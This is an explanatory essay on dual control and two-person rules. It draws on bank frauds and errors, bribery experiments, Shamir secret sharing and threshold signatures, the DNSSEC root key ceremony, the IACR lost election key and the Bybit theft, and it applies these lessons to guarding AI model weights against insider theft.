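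Barings, one of London's oldest merchant banks, collapsed in February 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million. Leeson traded futures and also ran the back office that settled and recorded his trades, which allowed him to hide his losses in an error account and report invented profits to London. Internal auditors had warned about his dual role in 1994 and recommended separating the two jobs, but he kept control of both.

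The official inquiry by the Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England, blamed Leeson's unauthorised trading and a basic failure of management and controls. The large sums that head office kept sending Singapore to support the trades were evidence of a problem, but nobody in London properly matched the money to customers' positions. Barings had other employees in Singapore, but the settlement clerks worked for Leeson, so there was no independent check on him there.

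Outsiders stole money from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, without any employee's consent. In February 2016 they broke into its computers and used legitimate credentials to send 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its dollars. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. Bangladesh recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, but the other $81 million reached the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos. A US criminal complaint made public in 2018 attributed the theft to hackers working for North Korea.

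The New York Fed received orders with valid credentials, and a computer can check a credential without identifying the person using it. The thieves also interfered with the records that would have alerted staff in Dhaka, and they struck as Bangladesh's weekend began, so staff reconciled the accounts late. Dual control requires that nobody can act without asking the keyholders, and here the thieves could. If the New York Fed had phoned a named official in Dhaka before carrying out such unusual orders, the thieves would have had to deceive or corrupt a person as well as compromise a computer.

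On 11 August 2020, Citibank made an honest mistake while handling payments to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. It meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its loan software was to enter the whole loan as paid off and direct the principal to an internal Citibank account. But as Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains, the software sent every payment out of the bank unless somebody overrode the default setting.

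Citibank staff tried to stop the system from paying out the principal by entering an internal account in a field labelled "PRINCIPAL". They also needed to set two other fields, "FRONT" and "FUND", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*. The maker, the checker and the approver all missed this, and Citibank sent out almost $900 million.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten investment firms kept more than $500 million between them. The trial court ruled in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) that they could keep it, partly because the payments matched the outstanding debt to the penny. An appeals court disagreed in September 2022 and called the result a "huge windfall" for the lenders, as reported in Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Citibank settled with all ten firms that December, according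 to Law360's case page *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), so recovery took more than two years of litigation.

Three people at Citibank each had a real veto, and as far as anyone has shown, all of them were honest. But their checks weren't independent, because they looked at the same screen and shared the same wrong belief about what its fields did. This was a common-cause failure, and a fourth person reading that screen might well have agreed with them.

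The transaction would also have satisfied most of Clark and Wilson's rules, since authorised people used an approved program and left a record. It would have been better to check how much money was about to leave the bank. The software warned that funds would go out, but some money was supposed to go out and the warning gave no amount. An approver who saw only the outgoing total would have compared $900 million with the expected $7.8 million and could have noticed the error without understanding the software.

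### Whether a second official reduces bribery

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, assuming that two officials are harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, noted that this advice had no theoretical analysis or traceable empirical evidence behind it, and tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

In the basic game, a briber offers an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter triples whatever the briber sends. An official who accepts can either keep the bribe and do nothing in return or deliver a favour, which earns the briber 16 units, costs the official 4 and costs outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors without Borders. Participants played ten rounds with the same partners for real money.

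Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If that failed too, the corrupt deal fell through, so either official could veto it.

Officials acting alone completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received a full bribe, and 42% when the two had to split it. If two officials had each agreed to a quarter of deals independently, only about 6% would have gone through (0.25 × 0.25). That benchmark is rough because both officials see the same offer and a generous one tempts them both, but pairs still completed more corrupt deals than officials acting alone.

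The veto failed while pairs were reaching agreement. When a pair's first choices differed, the corrupt deal still went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% of the time with split bribes. If the first disagreement had blocked the deal, pairs would have completed only about 24% and 22% of deals, slightly fewer than individuals did. People might have chosen differently had they known their first choice was final, but these figures suggest that the honest official usually had the power to stop the deal and gave it up.

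*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. The sample was 504 students from the universities of Kassel and Nankai, 64% of them women, according to the published data file (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015, *Converted data*). In the group version, teams of three played the briber and the official, and each team had to agree on one decision. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both roles and both countries, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

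Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the two-person rule to the people offering the bribe rather than to the official. Two potential bribers, who could not talk to each other, both had to agree before a bribe could go to the official. Adding the second briber made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

The groups that became more corrupt could talk, unlike the pairs that became less corrupt. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, tested whether this explains the difference in an experiment with 177 participants. In each of five rounds, a firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and both had to accept for the deal to succeed. In half the design, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first,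 while in the other half they had no contact.

Individual officials accepted 50% of bribes without chat and 52% with it, but the share that both officials accepted rose from 25% to 41%. If the two had chosen independently, both would have accepted 25% without chat and about 27% with it. Talking therefore made the officials more likely to choose alike, in refusing as well as accepting, without making the average official more corruptible. A rule that requires two people's consent is weakest when they always agree.

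Horten's experiment is weak evidence by itself. Participants received snacks instead of the money at stake, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The statistical test also treated each bribe as a separate observation, although the same people decided several times, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.025 implies. The result still fits the pattern of the larger studies and matches what Schikora saw when pairs argued.

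These games also make collusion easier than it would be in a bank. In Schikora's and Horten's designs, the briber routinely pays both officials, and neither can report the other. A dishonest bank clerk has to approach a checker who has been offered nothing and may call the police. The experiments therefore show what can happen after a briber has reached both people, but provide little evidence of how often a briber would reach both.

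### Why pairs can be more corrupt

Pairs are better than individuals at working out how to make the most money. Schikora's officials earned most by maintaining a profitable relationship with the briber, and pairs saw this more clearly. They refused small bribes to push up the next offer and reliably rewarded large ones. In Schikora's statistical model, an official acting alone would complete about 64% of deals at a bribe of 9 units, compared with 89% for a pair on full bribes. At a bribe of 2 units, the pair was less corrupt than the lone official.

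The messages support the same conclusion. Schikora classified 132 statements and found that only about 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders, while 56% argued for some strategy to earn more from the briber. When somebody did raise the harm, a partner usually answered with an argument about money, and it is hard to keep objecting when the only other person in the conversation has a plan that benefits you both. 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal.

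Sharing the gain can also make dishonesty feel generous. In an experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, two people rolled dice in private and earned money whenever they reported the same number. Chance would produce about 3.3 matches in 20 rounds, but pairs reported 16.3 on average, according to Pacific Standard's *When Cooperation Leads to Corruption*. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), combined results from 10,923 participants in 21 such tasks. In the combined results, people lied more when their partners lied and as the rounds went on. They lied less when it hurt a third party, and less in field studies than in laboratories, which is some reason for hope about real banks.

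Supervisors who check honestly can also lose goodwill. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to cheat for money and assigned each of them a leader who could check their reports. Participants judged the leaders who checked less often to be more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when the cheating benefited both people, but not when it came at the leader's expense. A bank supervisor who approves payments with little scrutiny may therefore become better liked, even if no one has proposed a fraud.

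Collusion is risky for criminals because a partner willing to cheat the bank may also be willing to cheat them. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which conspirators could betray each other. When participants had little information about one another's past behaviour, they often betrayed their partners and collaborated poorly. Making everyone's past reports public helped them collaborate dishonestly. People who cheated more when alone were also less trustworthy partners.

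Outside the laboratory, many people do find accomplices. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 51.4% of internal frauds involved more than one person, and a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded. Dual control may still prevent theft despite these figures, because they count only discovered frauds, and if dual control stops most people from stealing alone, a larger share of the remaining thefts will involve accomplices.

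### Rotation, compulsory leave and independent audit

Rotating staff breaks up partnerships before they can develop. The evidence on collusion supports rotation indirectly, because lying increases over repeated rounds and conspirators need to know whom they can trust. The colluders in KPMG's study also tended to be more senior and to have worked longer at the company than people who acted alone, though it could not compare them with honest employees of the same age and rank. The most direct test is a 2004 experiment by economist Klaus Abbink, who found less bribery when bribers and officials changed partners each round than when they stayed together.

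Abbink, however, separated bribers from officials, while a bank that rotates its checkers separates two officials from each other. Horten's experiment suggests that rotation may not be enough, because 30 seconds of chat raised the share of successful bribes even though participants had new partners in every round. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who would perform an operation, so that a conspiracy would work only by luck. That helps most if the clerk cannot learn who the checker is until the payment has been submitted, and cannot contact them privately afterwards. Rotation also has a drawback, since a checker who is new to the work knows less about what a normal payment looks like.

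Compulsory leave requires someone else to do an employee's job, which can expose fraud. US bank supervisors have recommended that employees in sensitive posts spend two consecutive weeks away each year, because many frauds need daily attention, such as a false entry each evening to cover the previous day's loss. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, reportedly took only four days off the year before. Such cases make the policy plausible but don't show how many frauds it catches. The policy fails if the absent employee can still log in, or if the replacement reports to them. Two weeks' leave would have achieved little in Leeson's case if his own clerks had covered for him.

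Independent audit has the best experimental support of the three, although the evidence does not come from bank auditors. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran a bribery game with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a "Monitor" could detect, report and penalise it, because participants believed the Monitor would expose them. Unlike Schikora's second official, who had a share in the deal, the Monitor had the job of uncovering it. This suggests that a bank gains more from a second person whose job is to find wrongdoing than from one who jointly makes the decision.

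Auditors need independent evidence and someone with the power to act on it. At Barings, the internal auditors identified the right weakness months before the collapse, but management did not fix it. Early in 1995 the bank's outside auditors questioned a gap of roughly £50 million in the Singapore accounts, then accepted forged letters from Leeson explaining it. He would have found it much harder to fake a confirmation that the auditors requested directly from the firm that supposedly owed the money.

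## Split cryptographic keys and shared signatures

Banks enforce dual control through software, while cryptographers can split a secret so that a minimum number of keyholders must combine their shares to use it. No administrator can switch off this requirement, and nobody can waive it if honest keyholders lose too many shares to meet it.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) opens with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. For every group of five, there must be at least one lock that none of its members can open, and there are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven.

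Adi Shamir, then at MIT, used points on a curve instead of locks. To share a secret so that any two of three keyholders can recover it, a dealer encodes the secret in a line and gives each keyholder a different point on it. Two points determine the line, but a single point lies on many lines, so one keyholder alone cannot recover the secret.

Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer picks a slope at random, in this case 3, and uses the line

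f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the shares are the next three values:

- Keyholder A receives f(1) = 8.
- Keyholder B receives f(2) = 11.
- Keyholder C receives f(3) = 14.

Any two of them can recover the secret. Between A's share and C's, the line rises by 14 − 8 = 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from A's share gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5.

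Without another share, A knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, or 12 with a slope of 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose among all 17 slopes with equal probability. A's share therefore leaves every secret as likely as it was before, and a faster computer would not help A find the right one.

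The wrap-around is necessary because, if the dealer used only ordinary whole numbers from zero upwards, A would know that the secret was at most 8. The dealer must also allow a slope of zero, even though every share would then equal the secret, because otherwise A could rule out 8 as the secret.

A real system uses a very large prime instead of 17, because anyone could try all 17 possible values. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, because three points determine one. In general, a k-of-n threshold needs a polynomial of degree k − 1.

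The dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the secret by drawing a new line through the same starting value. With a slope of 10, the shares become 15, 8 and 1. A thief who copied A's old share (8) and later stole B's new one (also 8) would calculate a slope of zero and the wrong secret, 8. Regular replacement therefore protects against someone who steals one share at a time, provided the keyholders destroy their old shares.

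Shamir wanted to protect valuable keys from both loss and theft. A single copy can be lost in one accident, but every additional copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key. He recommended splitting the key into n = 2k − 1 shares, any k of which can recover it, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 schemes. In a 2-of-3 scheme, if a fire destroys one share and a thief copies one of the remaining two, the owner can still recover the key and the thief cannot.

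The basic scheme does not protect against a keyholder who lies. If A falsely reports 9, A and B will calculate a secret of 7, and B cannot tell from the result that it is wrong. Meanwhile, A has learned B's true share and can work out the real secret in private. Later schemes let keyholders check one another's shares.

Some people can also be given more shares of a key than others. Shamir described a company where signing a cheque takes three shares. Each executive has one share, each vice-president has two and the president has three. The president can therefore sign alone, much as American presidents are exempt from the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

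### Rebuilding a key and signing without it

In Shamir's cheque-signing example, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, so Shamir saw no need to protect it from inspection. But it contains the entire key while it is signing. Someone who had secretly altered the machine could save a copy of the key when the executives approved a single cheque, and sign any cheque alone from then on.

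Rebuilding a key therefore briefly creates a single point of control, and the threshold provides no protection during that time. The same would be true of a key that encrypts an AI model's weights if its keyholders rebuilt the key on one computer.

Threshold signatures avoid this by never assembling the key. In an ordinary digital signature, the signer combines a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. In a threshold signature, each keyholder uses their own share to calculate a partial signature, without giving the share to anyone else, and a computer merges these into one signature that can be checked with the usual public key.

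A toy version using the same shares illustrates the idea. Suppose that signing a message means multiplying it by the secret key, modulo 17. With the key 5 and the message 4, the signature is 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves 3. A and B could recover the key by doubling A's share and subtracting B's, since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. They can apply the same recipe to partial signatures instead:

- A calculates 2 × 8 × 4 = 64, which leaves 13.
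- B calculates −11 × 4 = −44, which leaves 7.
- Together they have 13 + 7 = 20, which leaves 3.

This is the correct signature, and nobody had to calculate 5 to produce it. Multiplication would be insecure in practice, because anyone who saw the message and the signature could work out the key. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform but infeasible to reverse, and that still allow partial results to be combined into a valid signature.

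A dealer who creates the key and then splits it still knows the whole key. To prevent this, each keyholder can choose a random number and deal shares of it to the others. Everyone adds up the shares they receive to get a share of the key. The key is the total of the random numbers, and nobody knows that total.

A simpler alternative is to give each person their own complete key and have the receiving system count the signatures. Cryptocurrency users call this a multi-signature wallet, or "multisig". It records who signed, which an ordinary threshold signature usually does not. But anyone who can change the program that counts the signatures can also change the number required. The same choice arises in proposals for AI chips that run only with several parties' signatures.

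### The key to the internet's root zone

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer looking up a name can detect a forged answer. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, starting from the root zone, which lists top-level domains such as .org and .uk. The chain depends on one private key, the root key-signing key (KSK). Computers that check DNSSEC signatures store the matching public key as the starting point for their checks.

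Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) looks after this key and performs a set of functions known as IANA. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. The company Verisign maintains the root zone and signs it with its own keys. About four times a year, IANA staff and outside experts meet to sign Verisign's keys for the next three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

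The outsiders, called trusted community representatives, are volunteers from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 in active roles, from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. IANA bars anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, served from 2010 to 2013. IANA invites the representatives and considers their applications, so it helps choose the people who supervise it. It also rotates them slowly, and four of the 21 have served since 2010.

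Fourteen of the 21 are cryptographic officers, seven for a secure facility in California and seven for one in Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a facility's seven officers to activate the device that contains the key and to stay while it is active. Staff try to have at least four present in case one cannot perform the role, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*.

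Each hardware security module, a device that never connects to a network, holds a complete copy of the root key, and the officers do not hold shares of it. The threshold therefore controls the use of a complete key, and the device is a single point of control that IANA protects with safes and witnesses. The device can also destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the representatives.

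Each officer brings a physical key for a safe-deposit box inside the facility, and the box holds a smart card for activating the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also requires a guard key to open the box, held by the staff member who runs the ceremony. The smart cards have a PIN, but it is openly a formality, since the published policy sets it to 11223344 for all of them.

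The other seven representatives hold cards with shares of a different key, which decrypts backups of the root key. Any five of them could help to restore the root key after a disaster that destroyed the working equipment. This higher threshold suits cards that spend years in private hands and that IANA hopes never to use, but the backups can't be decrypted if more than two shares are lost. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires each holder to prove every year that they still have their card, and to travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update it.

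A normal ceremony needs about 13 people. An administrator carries out most of the steps from a script, while an internal witness records any departures from it. A second administrator and a second witness ensure that nobody is left alone in the ceremony room when the first pair enters the safe room. Two more people open the safes, one of which contains the signing devices and the other the credentials for activating them. An outside auditor and a representative of Verisign also attend.

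Staff film the ceremony and, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025) requires, keep records from the door controls, intrusion alarms and network. The administrator collects the signing system's logs. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025) requires the administrator to review the records with at least one trusted person from another role, and the administrator and the witness can access some logs only together. IANA then publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs and independent audit reports, according to its *DNSSEC Information*.

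These precautions matter because the staff control the building, the guard keys and the boxes that contain the officers' cards. Staff who conspired and had drills and enough time might not need the officers. The officers' keys, cameras and published records make this very hard to hide, but not mathematically impossible to do, as a missing share would in Shamir's scheme.

A mechanical fault delayed the 40th ceremony in El Segundo, California, although the participants were willing to take part. On 11 February 2020, the day before the ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance found that they could not open one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) announced a postponement on behalf of IANA and mentioned that staff might use the duplicate facility in Virginia instead. In *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) reported that staff had briefed the representatives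 on a repair plan.

The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would begin at about midnight UTC, roughly three days late, with a public live stream. The fault did not interrupt DNSSEC because an earlier ceremony had already produced the signatures then in use. The safe was in effect an additional keyholder, and no threshold allowed the staff to proceed without it. The repair also showed that a determined person could break into the safe in two days.

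The COVID-19 pandemic made the next ceremony, in April 2020, harder to arrange. Four representatives sent their deposit-box keys to IANA, and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The representatives had therefore consented in advance. Because staff held both their keys and the guard key, the representatives could no longer withhold consent at the ceremony.

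Cancelling would also have been dangerous because, as Domain Incite explained, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July without new signatures. The staff planned to generate nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so they would not soon have to ask for another exception. Under the current policy, producing signatures in advance requires Verisign's consent and approval from executives on both sides, and IANA keeps control of the signatures until they are due.

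The root key has changed twice since signing began in 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that the current key, KSK-2024, replaced KSK-2017 on 11 October 2026. IANA had published the new public key 21 months earlier, because computers that check DNSSEC signatures cannot verify the root zone after the change without it. A long standby period also gives IANA a replacement key that it could bring into use early.

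CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, published shortly before the switch, described the preparations as smooth and predictable. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan but it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March.

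### A lost key at the IACR

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for encryption researchers, found it could not open the result of its leadership election. Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025), citing the BBC, reports that members had voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots.

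Three trustees each held part of the key material, and Helios needed a contribution from all of them to decrypt the result. The society's announcement, reprinted in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, explained that this requirement stopped any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes. But one trustee irretrievably lost his private key. Schneier identified him as the cryptographer Moti Yung in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

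The IACR called the loss an honest mistake, and nothing suggests otherwise. But under a 3-of-3 threshold, a dishonest trustee could also have voided an election by claiming to have lost a key. Shamir had warned in 1979 that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group. heise online's *WTF* observed that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out.

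The society decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees, as Turner reported for the news site DIGIT. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla took his place.

Now that the threshold is two of the three trustees instead of all three, one lost key can no longer void an election, but two corrupt trustees can read the ballots. If the number of trustees stays the same, changing the threshold can't improve protection against both lost keys and corrupt trustees.

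Lowering the threshold was probably sensible for the IACR, because busy academics are more likely to lose a key than to conspire. The case for a lower threshold is weaker when the owner can replace what was lost but can't undo a leak. A society whose members feared retaliation for their votes might reasonably keep the 3-of-3 rule and accept an occasional failed election, since members can vote again but can't make exposed votes secret again.

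### A deceptive screen at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. Bybit had kept the money in a multi-signature wallet. Several authorised people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed the transaction that enabled the theft, so the thieves did not need to steal their keys.

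The attackers had tampered with an outside supplier's software, which the signers used to view and approve transactions. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets on their screens, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

The Bybit theft was closer to Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders than to the Bangladesh Bank theft, in which hackers used stolen credentials and did not need any employee's approval. Three honest people at Citibank misread the same screen, while at Bybit an attacker had deliberately made the screen misleading. The Bybit signers had separate keys but relied on the same source of information, so one successful attack deceived them all.

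Changing the threshold would therefore have done little to protect Bybit, although requiring one fewer trustee would have saved the IACR's election. Requiring one fewer signer at Bybit would only have left the thieves with one fewer person to deceive, and an extra signer using the same software would probably have signed too.

The wallet worked as its designers intended, in that it received enough valid signatures for the transaction. A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key to sign particular data. If the key's owner did so willingly, the signature is evidence that they consented to signing that data, but not that they understood what the data would do. Cryptographers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign".

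Signers can come closer to that property by checking the data on a separate device, with software from a different supplier, and comparing the result by phone before anyone signs. This takes time and some technical skill, and it fails if both programs rely on the same compromised component. The wallet can also be set to reject unusual transactions however many people sign them. It might send money only to addresses on an approved list and wait a day before accepting changes to that list. An attacker would then also have to deceive the signers about the list and avoid discovery during the delay.

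IANA uses both kinds of safeguard for the root key. Its policy limits the key almost entirely to signing one type of record, the root zone's set of public keys. Before signing, staff must authenticate the keys Verisign submits, either by tracing them to the previous set or by having recognised Verisign representatives vouch for them through a separate channel. IANA has plenty of time for this because it holds the signing ceremony only four times a year. An exchange that moves customers' money every day has much less time, and its staff have more reason to trust what the screen shows.

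## Access to model weights inside AI companies

A thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months. The thief can make more copies and nobody can recall them, so a two-person rule for weights has to work every time.

### Why weights are the asset to guard

The American research organisation RAND argued for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts in security and AI. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes vast amounts of data and computing power. It reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they might be able to work out from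 the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture and describe it to a rival, and RAND warned in a follow-up report on "algorithmic insights" that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A company can, by contrast, gather its weights on secured servers. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so the company can slow a theft by limiting the speed of connections out of those servers. Sending one terabyte takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second.

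Nuclear warheads mostly sit in bunkers, where inspectors can count them, while a popular model runs all day on many servers that all need access to its weights. Counting the known copies of the weights does not reveal a secret one. The Air Force got back the six warheads that left Minot by mistake, but a developer that lost control of its weights for 36 hours might never regain it. The two-person rule also has to cover every copy, including backups and leftovers from old experiments, because, as RAND pointed out, strong protection for the main copy achieves little if a less secure one exists elsewhere.

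RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's models. In both cases copies were already outside the developer, so requiring a second person to approve access to its own servers would not have helped. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that can help with a cyberattack keeps that ability after its developer has replaced it.

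### Anthropic's proposal and RAND's five levels

In July 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a two-person rule for the whole industry. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) described "two-party control" as necessary for securing advanced AI and called for it on all systems that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. Instead, an employee would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

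Anthropic argued that major technology companies already worked this way and that small AI developers could afford to do the same. It suggested that governments make the practice a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Since many developers rent their computers from those providers, the condition would reach much of the industry without a new law.

The time limit is useful even without the second person. If an employee needs access for two hours a week, a stolen password opens the system for about 1.2% of the week, unless the thief can also get a request approved.

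Anthropic's design is the weaker kind of two-person rule, in which a coworker approves a request for access but does not watch what the requester does with it. An employee who gets approval to open a server for a good reason can then copy something unrelated to the request. If requesters can choose whom to ask, they will probably learn which colleagues approve requests without reading them.

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer wants to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

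| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorization, and software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
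| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone and a fully isolated network |

Multi-party authorization first appears at SL3, where RAND also starts to count insiders among the attackers. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached only SL2.

At SL3, RAND also recommends giving fewer people access, but its experts disagreed strongly about how many. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

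Suppose each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one tries is about 9.5%, and with 30 people it is about 0.3%. Now suppose all 1,000 keep their access, but a thief needs the approval of one colleague, who wrongly approves one bad request in a hundred. The yearly risk of a successful theft falls to about 0.1%, so requiring a second person's approval appears to reduce the risk more than cutting the number of people with access to 30.

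But if a thief can ask ten of 999 colleagues in turn, and each decides independently, the yearly risk climbs back to almost 1%. The second approval is therefore more effective when fewer people have access and when a rule makes one refusal final.

Several experts warned RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain people open sensitive systems in an emergency or for legal reasons. A company lawyer or system administrator might be able to use every encryption key without the approvals that everyone else needs. At SL5, RAND would forbid any alternative route to the keys. The developer would then risk locking itself out, as the cryptographers did when they lost their election key.

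### What the SL5 draft requires

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029, and their draft lists the measures that take longest to prepare. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft sorts a developer's positions into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office staff at SenL-1 to the custodians of the weights at SenL-5. Four of its requirements bear directly on the two-person rule:

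- At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in the dual authorization of any operation on the weights. The company decides which commands need dual authorization, with emphasis on protected models and their encryption keys.
- Only SenL-5 staff may enter a "Red Zone", a hardened area with access to protected information, without an escort. Two authorised people must be present there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.
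- Systems with direct access to the weights must sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site. It runs only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- Hardware must limit how quickly data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

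The last two requirements provide part of the protection that other schemes leave to the second person. An approver cannot watch every file that a program opens, but the enclave can block untested programs. The speed limit still applies if two custodians collude, so they would have to carry the weights out on a drive, which explains why the draft also requires two people in the room.

The draft should specify whether the person who requests an operation can count as one of the two who authorise it. If so, a corrupt custodian who requests an operation needs only one careless colleague to approve it. The draft could also be read as allowing one custodian and an escorted repair technician to count as a pair. The Air Force prevents this by requiring a full two-person team to escort an unqualified visitor.

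### Whether private vetting is enough

The first open question that Thiergart and colleagues list is whether private vetting is adequate. Their scheme requires every employee to complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The company also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions on their work after they leave.

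A company can't search the government's intelligence files, so it may not discover that an applicant's cousin works for a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues recommend dual authorization partly to compensate for this weak vetting.

Requiring two people to approve access to the weights works well against an employee who decides alone to sell them. It works less well against a state with $1 billion to spend, which could bribe or threaten both approvers. Both approvers also passed the same screening, so a single flaw in it could compromise both. A spy agency that has learned how to get one recruit through the screening can coach a second. Choosing approvers from different teams helps a little, but it doesn't fix the screening.

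At SL5, RAND also recommends personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material. Vetting screens for disloyalty, but a loyal employee may still give in if someone threatens her children.

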